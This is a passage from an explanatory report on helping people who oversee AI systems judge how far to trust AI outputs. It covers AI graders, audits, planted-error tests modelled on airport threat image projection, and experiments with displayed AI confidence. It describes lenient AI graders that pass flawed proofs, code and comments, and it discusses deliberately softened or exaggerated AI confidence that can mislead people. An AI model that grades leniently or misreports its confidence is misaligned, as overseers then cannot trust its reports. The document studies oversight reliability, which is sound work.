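5. The next time the AI claims 90%, the belief in log-odds is 0.439 + 0.337 × 2.197 = 1.180, or 76.5%.

One error therefore lowers the person's belief in a claim the AI rates 90% likely by about 13 points. A correct answer would have raised it by only about 1 point, because the person already expected the AI to be right. The error also raises belief in a claim the AI rates 10% likely, from 29% to 43%, because it suggests that the AI's stated confidence is less informative than the person thought.

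If the AI's next 90% claim is correct, the rule restores only about 4 of the 13 points. In practice, vigilance may fade faster. It seemed to among the programmers who checked a coding agent's work, who may have relaxed after a single success.

The model correctly predicted 75% of participants' decisions. The fitted learning rates varied with the version and with whether the AI was right. With the overconfident AI, for example, baseline trust changed faster after wrong answers (a learning rate of 0.46) than after right ones (0.29). In the reversed version, people who learned the signal adjusted their sensitivity about 30 times as fast after the AI's errors as people who did not learn it.

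Overseers would usually find this kind of learning harder than the experiment's participants did. In the experiment, the AI's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly (an AUROC of about 0.998, calculated from the experiment's settings). The AI also made about 25 errors in 50 trials, while a model that is right 97% of the time would make one or two. Participants always found out immediately whether the AI was right. They could not check answers themselves, although overseers often can.

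The participants learned about one AI's signal, and Li and Steyvers did not test whether this made them better calibrated on anything else. Someone who has learned to discount claims one model makes with 60% confidence may wrongly discount those of a better-calibrated replacement. The participants also did not practice judging how well they had checked the AI's answers, which overseers need to do when an AI doesn't display its confidence.

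## When an AI supplies the right answers

Experts may need a long time to establish the right answers for an overseer's record. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Beyond Consensus* that it took 200 person-hours to label the comments that five language models had written on 366 faulty student programs. An AI grader can do this work instead. The grader is usually a language model that receives an output, instructions on what counts as correct, and sometimes a reference answer. It returns a verdict such as "pass" or "fail".

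An early test, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), found high agreement between AI graders and people. But most of the graders favored whichever answer came first, and they could also favor longer answers. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, Stone and Opel, and Martin and Mandel all trained people on questions with known answers, so their results don't show what people would learn from a faulty grader. We can work that out with simple arithmetic if we assume that people follow the feedback.

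### Random errors teach underconfidence

Suppose the grader's verdict is wrong at rate *e*, equally often for correct and incorrect outputs. If a share *a* of the outputs that an overseer approves are correct, the share that pass is

$$\text{apparent accuracy} = a(1-e) + (1-a)e$$

If an overseer gives each of 100 outputs a 95% chance of being correct, and 95 are correct, the overseer is perfectly calibrated on them. A grader with a 10% error rate would, on average, fail 9.5 of the correct outputs and pass 0.5 of the five wrong ones, so 86 would pass. Judged by those grades, the overseer would appear overconfident by 9 points.

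Because the Brier score now measures agreement with the grader, stating 86% gives an expected score of 0.1204, which is better than the 0.1285 for stating 95%. An overseer who learns to state 86% will make worse decisions. If a bad approval is as harmful as ten escalations, an output is worth approving when confidence in it is above 90%. At 86%, the overseer escalates every one of these outputs, which doubles the average loss per output from the equivalent of half an escalation to one.

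Random errors pull every measured accuracy toward 50%, and they distort high accuracies most:

| True accuracy | Apparent accuracy with 5% grader errors | With 10% | With 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 94.1% | 89.2% | 79.4% |
| 95% | 90.5% | 86.0% | 77.0% |
| 75% | 72.5% | 70.0% | 65.0% |
| 60% | 59.0% | 58.0% | 56.0% |

The problem is therefore worst for people who oversee very accurate systems. A longer record doesn't fix it, because averaging over many judgments reduces the effect of luck but not this bias.

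### Shared blind spots hide overconfidence

An AI grader's errors are unlikely to be purely random. A plausible explanation or tidy code may mislead both the overseer and the grader, so that they miss the same mistakes.

Suppose an overseer accepts 100 outputs at 95% confidence, but only 80 are correct. The grader passes all 80, along with 15 of the 20 wrong ones. With 95 passes on record, the overseer appears perfectly calibrated, despite being overconfident by 15 points. If a bad approval is as harmful as ten escalations, approving these outputs does as much harm as 200 escalations, twice as much as escalating them all. But because the grader failed only five outputs, the approvals appear to do only as much harm as 50 escalations.

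The feedback is even worse for someone who starts out well calibrated. An overseer who rated the same outputs at 80% would appear underconfident by 15 points, and following the feedback would make them overconfident.

A grader this lenient is realistic, at least among models released by mid-2025. Jain and colleagues tested 14 models on the comments about student programs, and most passed over 96% of the valid comments but caught less than 25% of the invalid ones. Overall accuracy hid this weakness because only about 7.5% of the comments were invalid. A grader that passes 96% of valid comments and catches 25% of invalid ones agrees with the experts about 91% of the time, slightly less than the 92.5% it would reach by passing every comment.

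Adding graders helps less than one might expect. A majority vote of the 14 models caught only 19.2% of invalid comments, while a rule that let any four models reject a comment caught 30.9%. Voting works when graders make different mistakes, but *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found correlations of 0.66 to 0.97 between the votes of graders from the same model family. At a correlation of 0.7, nine votes carry about as much information as 1.4 independent ones.

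### How often AI graders agree with people

Researchers usually evaluate a grader by comparing its verdicts with people's. Some agreement happens by chance, so they often report kappa (κ), which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

Recent results vary widely. *SLR-Eval* (2026) had AI models and two human reviewers check software specifications against detailed criteria. *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (Sorani, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) compared AI and expert verdicts on research-level number theory proofs and their supporting code. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) planted errors in correct solutions to 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad problems and asked models to grade them from 0 to 7. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to grade a chatbot that answers students' questions about policy.

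| Work graded | κ, AI with people | κ, people with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Software specifications (*SLR-Eval*) | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Olympiad proofs, with a reference solution and marking scheme (Ospanov and colleagues) | below 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Olympiad proofs, without either | at most 0.53 | 0.76 |
| Research proofs (Sorani and colleagues) | 0.50 | – |
| Code supporting research proofs | 0.26 | – |
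| Correctness of a chatbot's answers (*Unjamming Deferrals*) | 0.14 | – |

These studies used different versions of κ, so small differences between rows mean little. But the values vary enough to show that a grader that does well on one task may not do well on another.

The software graders had specific criteria to check, which probably made their job easier. The Olympiad results also suggest that graders depend heavily on reference material, which an organization will rarely have for new work.

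Sorani and colleagues used Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, which are recent but not their makers' strongest models. On code, the models agreed with the experts 54.2% of the time, as often as a grader that always gave the most common verdict. Most disagreements arose because the models were too lenient. The researchers then built a more careful procedure that ran the code, summarized the code and the written proof separately, and compared the summaries. Agreement on code rose to 63.3%, and the share of verdicts that wrongly marked code as correct fell from 23.6% to 11.7%. Agreement on written proofs did not improve, because the models passed fewer flawed proofs but rejected more correct ones.

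Some graders are too strict. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a grader of legal answers agreed with people 88.3% of the time, and nearly all of its errors were rejections of correct answers. People judged 72% of the answers correct, but the grader passed only 62.1%. An overseer who correctly gave each answer a 72% chance of being right would appear overconfident by about 10 points when scored against the grader's verdicts.

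An overall figure can also hide large differences between criteria. *Project KALEIDOSCOPE* (Tan, Jaggi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models as graders of chatbot answers for Singapore's government technology agency. The best model's κ was 0.82 for detecting bias but only 0.17 for judging coherence. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (Singh, Purwar and Srivastava, 2026) compared human and AI scores for customer-service calls to a telecom company. The scores were close on how efficiently the agent used its turns, but on two safety measures the human scores were three to six times the AI scores. If an overseer's main job is to catch safety problems, a grader's average agreement over all criteria is weak evidence of whether its feedback is reliable.

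AI graders may also do worse on AI-written work, which is the kind that overseers check. *BenGER* (2026) tested whether GPT-5.4-mini could grade solutions to German legal problems in place of an expert. The model passed on solutions written by people but failed on solutions written by language models.

### Why agreement is different from being right

The people an AI grader is compared with may be wrong, or may be judging something else. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared a single AI grader with two groups who had rated the same 1,600 news summaries. The grader's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the ratings of three experts, but at only 0.03 to 0.07 with those of five crowdworkers.

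The crowdworkers' ratings agreed well with one another, so they weren't random. But they depended partly on which article a summary covered and hardly at all on which system had written it, while the experts' ratings did differ between systems. Compared with the smallest grader tested, one 64 times its size agreed much more with the experts but no more with the crowdworkers. Narayanan does not conclude that the experts were right. The experts also followed a different procedure, in which they could see one another's scores before a second round of rating. An organization that reports its grader's agreement with "humans" should therefore say who they were and how they worked.

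Expert reviewers are inconsistent too. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of open-source projects reviewed code changes without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. They accepted only 68% of the human-written changes that their projects had already adopted. A grader that agreed perfectly with these maintainers would fail almost a third of that code.

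Agreement between a grader and people is most misleading when both miss the same errors. In a study by Kaufman and colleagues, programmers recognized only 49% of incorrect assertions. A grader that agreed perfectly with those programmers would also pass about half of the incorrect assertions.

A grader can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 and human raters score AI behavior in 50 difficult scenarios. The scores were closely correlated (r = 0.84), but the grader and the raters rarely agreed on which failures had occurred (F1 = 0.11, where 1 would mean they identified exactly the same ones). An overseer might reasonably use such a grader's scores to check their own calibration, but could learn to look for the wrong mistakes if they relied on its explanations.

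For code, automated tests can replace the AI grader, but they can also be wrong. METR found that the share of AI-written changes that passed a benchmark's tests was about 24 percentage points higher than the share maintainers would accept, after adjusting for the maintainers' inconsistency. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, and some rejections were about style rather than function. Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that developers often write tests for one specific change, so the tests may reject other valid solutions.

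Formal proofs provide a much better answer key. The proof checker Lean verifies every line, so a reviewer only has to confirm that the definitions and the statement match the problem and that the proof assumes nothing it shouldn't. Few of the outputs that overseers review are formal proofs.

### Expert audits of a random sample

Experts can measure a grader's error rates by checking a random sample of outputs themselves, preferably before they see the grader's verdicts. For *SciIntBench* (2026), which tests whether models follow the norms of research integrity, three people labeled 1,000 responses, 200 for each of five styles of request. Comparing the styles showed that agreement was lowest for covert requests, which a single overall figure would not have shown.

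The audit should include outputs that the grader failed as well as those it passed. In *LemmaBench* (2026), mathematicians reviewed 44 proofs that an AI grader had passed and confirmed 67–83% of them, depending on the model. This review measures how reliable a pass is, but not how many correct proofs the grader rejects.

Audits need large samples when errors are rare. If 5% of outputs are wrong, a random sample of 200 will contain about ten wrong ones. The audit must then estimate the grader's catch rate, the share of wrong outputs it marks as wrong, from those ten. If the measured rate is 25%, its standard error is about 14 percentage points.

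An organization can also reject a grader that does badly in the audit. Tan and colleagues count a grader's scores only if its macro F1, the average of its F1 scores for each possible verdict, is above 0.5 on answers that people have labeled. If no grader qualifies, people do the scoring. The threshold is adjustable, and it should be much higher for scoring overseers, because coin flips would score about 0.5 on a yes-or-no question with equally common answers.

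### Correcting for a measured error rate

Once an audit has measured the grader's error rates, a formula can remove their average effect. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

$$\text{true accuracy} = \frac{p + c - 1}{s + c - 1}$$

Here *p* is the share of outputs that the grader passes, *s* is the share of correct outputs that it passes, and *c* is its catch rate. The formula gives the true accuracy in both examples. With random errors, *p* is 0.86 and both *s* and *c* are 0.90, so the result is 0.76/0.80, or 95%. With shared blind spots, *p* is 0.95, *s* is 1 and *c* is 0.25, so the result is 0.20/0.25, or 80%.

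The correction also magnifies noise, especially when the grader is weak. Dividing by 0.25 makes chance variation in the pass rate four times as large. Even when the error rates are known exactly, 100 AI verdicts in the blind-spot example are only as informative about the overseer's accuracy as 21 expert checks.

In practice, the error rates are also uncertain. If the audit had put the catch rate at 20% instead of 25%, the corrected accuracy would have been 75%. Lee and colleagues consider a grader that passes 90% of correct outputs and catches 70% of wrong ones. In one of their examples, narrowing the 95% confidence interval to 10 points takes about 200 human labels, even with unlimited AI verdicts.

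The correction can fail if the audit measures the grader's catch rate on an unrepresentative sample. Suppose the grader catches 60% of all wrong outputs, but only 25% of those the overseer approved. An organization that uses 60% in the formula will get an accuracy of 92% instead of 80%, so an overconfident overseer who approved outputs at 95% confidence will still look almost calibrated. To correct the record for those outputs, the audit should sample from them.

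The formula corrects totals but not individual verdicts. An organization could safely tell an overseer that about 80% of their approvals were right, but it wouldn't know which ones were wrong. AI grading with this correction is therefore better for summarizing an overseer's record than for giving outcome feedback on each judgment.

### Fake threats in airport baggage

Organizations can avoid relying on a grader by mixing test items with known answers into the overseer's work. For example, an overseer of a coding agent might occasionally receive code in which an expert has planted a bug. The idea is old. Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, quote Broadbent's 1964 discussion of similar proposals for people who monitor radar screens or inspect industrial products.

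Airports have used the method on a large scale, under the name threat image projection. The system adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. Screeners who see something suspicious press a button and immediately learn whether the threat was fake. If it was, they inspect the bag again without the added image. They also see a message if they miss a fake threat. Besides measuring performance, the method exposes screeners to threats more often, because people tend to overlook things they rarely encounter.

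The largest study here, *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, covers about 1.2 million fake threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport between 2015 and 2019. The researchers first asked how many fake threats it takes to measure one screener's detection rate. They judged this by reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between screeners. The usual minimum is 0.7 for a first indication and 0.8 when a score has consequences, such as compulsory retraining.

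| Reliability | Fake threats needed per screener, first half-year | Eighth half-year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 93 | 189 |
| 0.8 | 159 | 324 |
| 0.9 | 357 | 728 |

The requirement roughly doubled because the average detection rate rose to around 90%. Most screeners then had similar scores, which made it harder to tell them apart. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest images when the average approaches 90%.

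The scores do predict performance on more realistic tests. The airport also ran 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through security, and screeners found the items in 79% of them. Screeners whose detection rate for fake threats was one standard deviation higher had almost 50% higher odds of passing a covert test. But screeners detected a larger share of the fake threats than of the items in covert tests, so their scores overstated how well they detected real items. One possible reason is that some of the fake threat images look artificial. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger warn in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* that this may undermine the method. Planted bugs would have the same weakness if overseers could recognize them by their style.

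It is less clear whether the feedback improves detection. Maguire and Dunn made this a central question in an early American test plan. Detection rates rose at the European airport, which is consistent with learning, but Buser and colleagues point out that the rise could also come from better training, the selection of better screeners, or familiarity with repeated images. Every screener saw fake threats, so there was no comparison group.

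The airport data can't show whether screeners were calibrated, because screeners did not state probabilities and the system did not record reliable figures for false alarms. A catch rate can still help an overseer work out how confident to be in the outputs they approve. Suppose 20% of an AI's outputs are wrong, and an overseer approves every correct output and catches 60% of planted errors. If real errors are equally hard to find, 8 wrong outputs get through for every 80 correct ones, so 91% of approved outputs are right. If real errors are harder to find and the overseer catches only 40% of them, the figure falls to 87%. To do this calculation, the overseer also needs the AI's error rate, which someone has to measure with an audit.

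Collecting enough test items would take most overseers a long time. The airport added fake threats to 2.9% of bags, so a screener had to inspect about 3,450 bags to see 100 of them. An overseer who reviews 20 outputs a day would need more than eight months at that rate. Planting errors in 10% of outputs would cut this to 50 working days, but the overseer might come to believe that the AI makes more mistakes than it does. Revealing each planted error soon after the overseer's judgment would help prevent that belief and let someone remove the error before the code is used.

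Buser and colleagues warn that immediate feedback could mislead airport screeners who encounter threats only as fake images. Once the system reports that a bag contains no fake image, they may assume it is safe. An overseer could similarly dismiss a real bug after learning that nobody planted it. Airports counter this with covert tests, which the system does not announce. The equivalent for AI oversight would be to send some planted errors through the normal workflow and reveal them only after the overseer finishes the review.

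## Learning from the probabilities an AI displays

Personal scores and AI graders require someone or something to decide whether each judgment was right. An AI's displayed probability could teach without that step. Suppose a trainee rates an output 95% likely to be correct, then sees that an AI gave it 70%. The trainee still doesn't know whether the output is correct, but now has a capable AI's estimate to compare with their own. After a hundred such comparisons, the trainee might have learned which kinds of output to doubt, which would improve discrimination. Or the trainee might have noticed only that the AI's probabilities are usually lower, and lowered all of their own.

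Many AI systems compute a probability with every prediction, so displaying it takes almost no extra work. An image classifier, for example, estimates the chance that a picture belongs to a category. But some of these probabilities are unsuitable because they don't measure the chance that the system's answer is right. A language model, for instance, computes a probability for each possible next word.

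### Three displays of one model

The most direct test is a preprint from November 2026, *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration*, in which 300 people in the United States judged images of white blood cells. Half of the cells were blasts, immature cells that are a sign of cancer when there are too many of them. The participants were online volunteers whom the researchers expected to be novices. After studying 40 examples, they went through three phases in a single session, which typically took about 48 minutes:

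1. They stated the probability that each of 100 cells was a blast, and saw the true answer after each judgment.
2. They judged 100 more cells, and saw an AI's prediction after each judgment instead of the true answer.
3. They judged 180 cells with no AI and no feedback. Their Brier score on this unaided test set their chance of winning a $4 bonus.

The AI was an image classifier, and the researchers told participants that its accuracy was about 94%. They randomly assigned 100 people to each of three displays. The first group saw the model's original probabilities, which were too cautious. The second saw the same probabilities after the researchers had corrected them with a log-odds curve. The corrected probabilities were well calibrated, and more than 80% of them were either at most 10% or at least 90%. The third group saw only the word "blast" or "non-blast". All three displays indicated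 the same answer for every cell, so only the displayed certainty differed.

The table compares the first phase with the unaided test, leaving out repeated cells.

| | Cautious probabilities | Calibrated probabilities | Category only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0.063 → 0.041 | 0.062 → 0.068 | 0.067 → 0.067 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.206 → 0.159 | 0.208 → 0.216 | 0.214 → 0.215 |
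| Log-odds slope (1 is ideal) | 0.29 → 0.55 | 0.28 → 0.28 | 0.29 → 0.33 |
| Discrimination (higher is better) | 0.058 → 0.068 | 0.059 → 0.061 | 0.047 → 0.052 |
| Accuracy | 70% → 74% | 69% → 72% | 67% → 70% |

Only the cautious display improved calibration. It cut calibration error by about a third, and the 95% intervals for its advantage over the other two displays exclude zero. Accuracy rose by similar amounts in all three groups. Discrimination rose slightly more with the cautious display, but the difference between groups could be due to chance.

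The participants who improved were still far from calibrated. According to the fitted curve, when the average member of this group gave a cell a 90% chance of being a blast, it was one about 68% of the time before they saw the AI and 76% of the time afterwards. If someone should act only when a blast is at least 80% likely, then before the participant saw the AI, their stated probability had to be at least about 99% to justify acting, compared with about 93% afterwards.

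The gain was still large enough to matter. The group with the cautious display had a final Brier score of about 0.22, which combines calibration error, discrimination and the uncertainty of 0.25. The other two groups scored about 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% every time.

### Why the calibrated display did not help

At first, participants classified about 70% of cells correctly, but almost half of the probabilities they stated were at most 10% or at least 90%. They needed to see less confident judgments, which a calibrated AI that is right 94% of the time can't provide because its average confidence has to be about 94%. A novice who says 95% and then sees that the AI's probability is 97% has no reason to reconsider.

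As AI systems become more accurate, their calibrated probabilities should become more useful for making decisions but even less useful for teaching overconfident people to be cautious. If an AI were always right, its calibrated probabilities would all be 0% or 100%, and seeing them would be the same as seeing the answers. Participants had already received this kind of outcome feedback 100 times in the first phase and remained very overconfident.

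The original display was cautious because its developers had trained the model to predict skilled annotators' estimates of how likely each cell was to be a blast, after correcting and averaging them. The model therefore learned a human level of uncertainty while becoming more accurate than the novices. Its calibration error was 0.036, the square root of which is 0.19, so its probabilities were typically up to 19 points too close to 50%. This suggests an average confidence somewhere in the high 70s. That was much too low given the model's accuracy but not far above the novices' accuracy.

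Hegeman and colleagues conclude that the number that best describes a model's certainty is not always the best one to show a learner. Their three displays came from one model at one level of accuracy, so they could not test how cautious a display should be to teach best.

### Whether participants learned which cells were hard

As with the analysts' course, the improvement could reflect skill or just lower confidence. Participants might have learned which cells were hard, or become less sure about all of them.

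In a simplified example, a participant gives a 90% chance to whichever cell type seems likelier, but is right on 80% of easy cells and 60% of hard ones. There are equal numbers of each, so overall accuracy is 70%. The participant could become calibrated by saying 70% for every cell, or by saying 80% for easy cells and 60% for hard ones. Accuracy is 70% either way, but only the second method helps a doctor decide which cells to check again.

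Hegeman and colleagues separated the two by using the log-odds curve in reverse. They fitted a curve to each participant's judgments in each phase and replaced every stated probability with the frequency that the curve implied. This correction cancels any uniform change in caution. In the example, 90% before training becomes 70%, and 70% after training stays at 70%, so the corrected probabilities show no change. If the participant had learned to say 80% in some cases and 60% in others, the corrected probabilities would be more spread out than before. The statistician David Blackwell showed in 1951 that a wider spread around the same average means better information for any decision.

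The corrected probabilities spread out slightly between the first phase and the test, but by about the same amount in every group. People who had seen only categories did as well as people who had seen a probability for each cell. If participants had learned from the AI's probabilities which cells were hard, the two groups that saw probabilities should have gained more. The researchers conclude that people mostly adopted the AI's general level of certainty. This change roughly halves the log-odds of every judgment, so 99% becomes 92% and 70% becomes 61%.

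This conclusion is plausible, but the evidence doesn't rule out a small amount of learning about individual cells. The researchers compared the spreads by looking at graphs, without a statistical test, and had not planned this analysis. The discrimination scores don't rule out such learning either. In the example, learning which cells are hard raises discrimination by 0.01, from 0.04 to 0.05. The 95% intervals for the cautious display's extra gain run from −0.003 to 0.014 against the category display and from −0.001 to 0.017 against the calibrated one, so both include 0.01.

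The probabilities were also difficult to learn from because participants saw each one only once, beside a complicated image, with no explanation of what made the cell doubtful. Hegeman and colleagues suggest that an AI may have to respond to each learner's errors to teach them which cells are hard.

### Confidence that drifts toward the AI's

People's confidence can also rise toward an AI's. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, asked 270 people in the United States to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants saw eight facts about each person, such as age, occupation and years of education, and used a slider to give their prediction and their confidence in it.

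Participants made 40 predictions alone, then 40 with an AI, then 40 alone again. In the middle stage, they gave their own prediction and confidence before seeing the AI's. The AI was right 80% of the time and its average confidence was 80.4%, so it was almost perfectly calibrated overall. Participants were right about 64% of the time, and their accuracy did not change significantly between stages.

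The researchers measured the gap between each participant's average confidence and the AI's. A shrinking gap is a sign of confidence alignment, in which a person's confidence moves toward an AI's. The table shows how much the gap has shrunk since the first stage, in standard deviations.

| | While working with the AI | After the AI was gone |
|---|---|---|
| All participants | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| No feedback on correctness | 0.53 | 0.41 |
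| Immediate feedback on correctness | 0.32 | Not significant |

As in the blood-cell experiment, the drift partly persisted after the AI was removed. Here it was usually harmful. In the middle stage, 201 of the 270 participants (74%) were overconfident but less confident than the AI, so moving toward the AI's confidence took them further from their own accuracy. Another 25 were overconfident and more confident than the AI, so the drift helped them. The remaining 44 were underconfident and could benefit as long as they did not drift too far.

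Before working with the AI, more accurate participants tended to be slightly more confident (r = 0.17). In the later stages, this relationship was no longer detectable (r = 0.06 and 0.03). If everyone's confidence moves toward the same number, their confidence becomes less useful for judging who is likely to be right.

Immediate feedback probably helped because it gave people evidence about their own accuracy to weigh against the AI's example. In all three stages, the participants who received it learned after every prediction whether they had been right. Their confidence still moved toward the AI's while they worked with it, but the gap between the two afterwards was not significantly different from the gap at the start (p = 0.09). Outcome feedback alone has a poor record of improving calibration, so limiting the AI's influence on people's confidence may be one of its better uses.

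Li and colleagues also varied the AI's role. It advised some participants, worked as an equal partner with others, and made the final decision while the rest watched. The role made no detectable difference to the drift. This matters for oversight because the participants who only watched were in much the same position as someone monitoring an automated system.

The experiment had no group that completed all three stages without an AI, so practice could explain some of the drift. Most participants started out less confident than the AI, and any general rise in confidence would have brought them closer to it. In Niu and Harvey's inflation experiment, people without feedback became more confident through practice alone. Li and colleagues point out that some participants who started out more confident than the AI became less confident, which a general rise can't explain. However, unusually high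 averages also tend to fall when people take a second test. The blood-cell experiment is stronger evidence on this point because its groups had equal practice and differed only in the display.

### How one mechanism fits both experiments

An AI's probabilities improved people's calibration in one of the two experiments and harmed it in the other. Confidence alignment, the drift of a person's confidence toward the AI's, accounts for both results. Whether the drift helps depends on the person's accuracy, the person's confidence and the AI's confidence.

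The table assumes that people move halfway toward the AI's average confidence. The accuracies are close to those in the experiments, but the starting confidence levels are illustrative.

| | Person's accuracy | Person's confidence | AI's confidence | Confidence after the drift | Overconfidence, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, calibrated AI | 64% | 72% | 80% | 76% | 8 → 12 |
| Blood cells, calibrated AI | 70% | 88% | 94% | 91% | 18 → 21 |
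| Blood cells, cautious AI | 70% | 88% | 78% | 83% | 18 → 13 |

The blood-cell rows roughly match the results. Expected calibration error fell by about 5 points with the cautious display and did not clearly change with the calibrated one. The calibrated display's confidence was already close to the novices' own, so it could raise theirs only slightly.

Li and colleagues anticipated this use of the drift when they suggested pairing overconfident people with less confident AIs. But the same drift could harm underconfident overseers. An overseer who is right 85% of the time but only 75% confident would gain little from a display averaging 78%, and a display averaging 65% would make them even more underconfident. An organization would need to know whether each overseer is overconfident or underconfident before choosing a display. Finding out can take 100 checked judgments, which removes much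 of the effort saved by using a display instead of a personal score.

It is less clear why people's confidence drifts toward the AI's. They may imitate the AI without noticing, as people who make decisions together tend to converge on a shared level of confidence. They may also reason from the AI's confidence. A novice who knows that the AI is right 94% of the time, and sees that it is only 70% confident about a cell, could sensibly conclude that a beginner shouldn't be 95% confident. This explanation fits the income experiment less well, because an AI's high confidence is weak evidence that a less accurate person should be confident.

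Performance feedback may have reinforced the lesson in the blood-cell experiment. After every 50 cells in the first two phases, participants saw what their chance of winning the bonus would have been, based on their Brier score. Anyone who had become more cautious in the second phase would probably have seen that chance improve. All three groups received this feedback, so it can't explain the difference between them by itself, but the cautious display may have worked partly by getting people to try lower numbers and see that these improved their chance of winning. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people would learn as much from the display without performance feedback.

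Withholding the true answers in the second phase may also have strengthened the drift, since feedback weakened it in the income experiment. But the drift probably didn't depend on withholding them. Hegeman and colleagues mention a similar earlier experiment in which participants saw the true answer and the AI's prediction together after every judgment, and the choice of display still made a difference.

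### Whether a softened probability is honest

If cautious displays teach better, a training program might make an accurate AI's probabilities less extreme before showing them. A trainee who sees "76% probability of being a blast" will take this as the AI's best estimate. If cells with that label are blasts 95% of the time, the trainee has learned something false about both the cell and the AI.

Hegeman and colleagues say their result does not justify secretly misreporting a model's uncertainty. They distinguish the calibrated probability from the teaching signal. In their view, the calibrated probability should stay available and be accurately disclosed, and any altered version of it should be explicit, made for a specific purpose and subject to governance.

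Softening isn't the only way to get a useful number, since the researchers' cautious display was the model's original output and they had altered the calibrated one. The developers had trained the model to predict the averaged judgments of skilled annotators, so a trainer could label its output as an estimate of how sure skilled people would be about the cell. If the estimate is good, this label misleads nobody, and the number may be closer to what a novice needs to know.

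Nobody has shown that people still learn from an AI's cautious probabilities once they know those probabilities are too low. Participants in the blood-cell study knew the AI's accuracy, but the reported instructions did not warn them that its probabilities were too low for that accuracy. Such a warning may do little harm if people imitate the AI automatically. But if they doubt themselves because a very accurate AI gives low probabilities, the warning removes their reason to do so. An experiment could test this by showing two groups the same cautious probabilities and telling only one group that they are too low.

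The closest evidence is about people making decisions with an AI's help, and it is discouraging. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, had people identify cities from photographs with an AI that was right 70% of the time. When the AI's average confidence was 60%, only 29% of participants recognized that it was underconfident. In a second experiment, the researchers told participants about the miscalibration and gave them feedback on their answers and overall performance. The share who recognized the underconfidence rose to 76%, but trust in the AI's predictions fell and the final decisions did not improve. Because the experiment combined disclosure with feedback, it can't show which one lowered trust.

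Softening the AI's displayed confidence is also a poor choice for real decisions. In the first of those experiments, the AI's advice raised accuracy by 11.9 points when its confidence was calibrated but only 6.5 points when it was underconfident, because people rejected more of its correct answers. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues found the same problem in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, a study of 184 people solving logic puzzles. Participants who started with a wrong answer were much more likely to reject the AI's correct answer if it was shown with low confidence.

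The best distortion for a live decision may even be in the opposite direction. In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) gave people advice that was about 80% accurate on four tasks, such as dating paintings and detecting sarcasm. After seeing the advice, people changed their answers only about half the time. The researchers modeled how people responded and used that model to exaggerate the advice's confidence, which improved people's final answers. They acknowledge that the altered confidence can mislead users, and say they are not proposing the method for practical use. Exaggeration is also risky because in the city experiment an overconfident AI raised accuracy by only 7.2 points, compared with 11.9 for a calibrated one.

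One number therefore can't serve both purposes well. *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (Noti and Donahue, 2025) models a related trade-off, in which an algorithm chooses which information a person considers. It can select information the person already knows how to use, which helps immediately, or more informative material that the person has to learn to use, which lowers accuracy at first. The more weight the algorithm gives to future decisions, the more it should favor the more informative material. An organization can avoid much of the conflict between the two purposes by using cautious displays only in practice sessions on old cases, where a wrong judgment harms nobody, and calibrated probabilities in real work.

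### How far this carries to overseers

The blood-cell result comes from one experiment with novices doing one visual task, and the unaided test followed immediately. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the caution would last until the next day or carry over to a different task. Experts have a better sense of their own accuracy, so they might respond less or might not need to learn this caution.

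The cells were also evenly divided between blasts and non-blasts, and participants knew it. Overseers usually face a much less even split. If an AI's outputs are right 97% of the time, an overseer who learned from hard practice cases to avoid high probabilities could escalate good work. Practice items should therefore contain errors at about the same rate as the overseer's real work, even though this makes training slower.

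The biggest difference between these experiments and oversight is what the probability describes. In both experiments, people rated their own judgments about a cell or a stranger's income. An overseer often has to estimate whether the AI's output is right, and a calibrated AI's confidence in that output is direct evidence of this, so moving toward that number can be reasonable. Li and Steyvers found that people with immediate feedback can also learn to correct for an AI that is consistently overconfident or underconfident.

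The confidence an AI displays doesn't measure how well a reviewer checks its work. Suppose a reviewer who catches half of the bugs in an AI's code spends all day looking at outputs marked "95% confident". The number may be accurate for the code, but if the reviewer's confidence in their own checking drifts toward 95% as well, they may stop testing too early. Neither experiment measured this drift. The income experiment suggests that promptly telling reviewers whether their own verdicts were right, while they can see the AI's confidence, could guard against it.

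## Written feedback and coaching from language models

A language model could read an overseer's past judgments, along with any reasons the overseer wrote down, and write comments on them. An assistant that gives its opinion while someone is still deciding, such as a language model that helps with live forecasts, is a different tool with its own risk of overreliance.

A limited search of preprints found no experiment in which a language model wrote feedback on people's probability judgments about AI output. In the closest studies, students and online volunteers received feedback on their estimates, essays, exam answers or use of AI.

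### What words can add to a score

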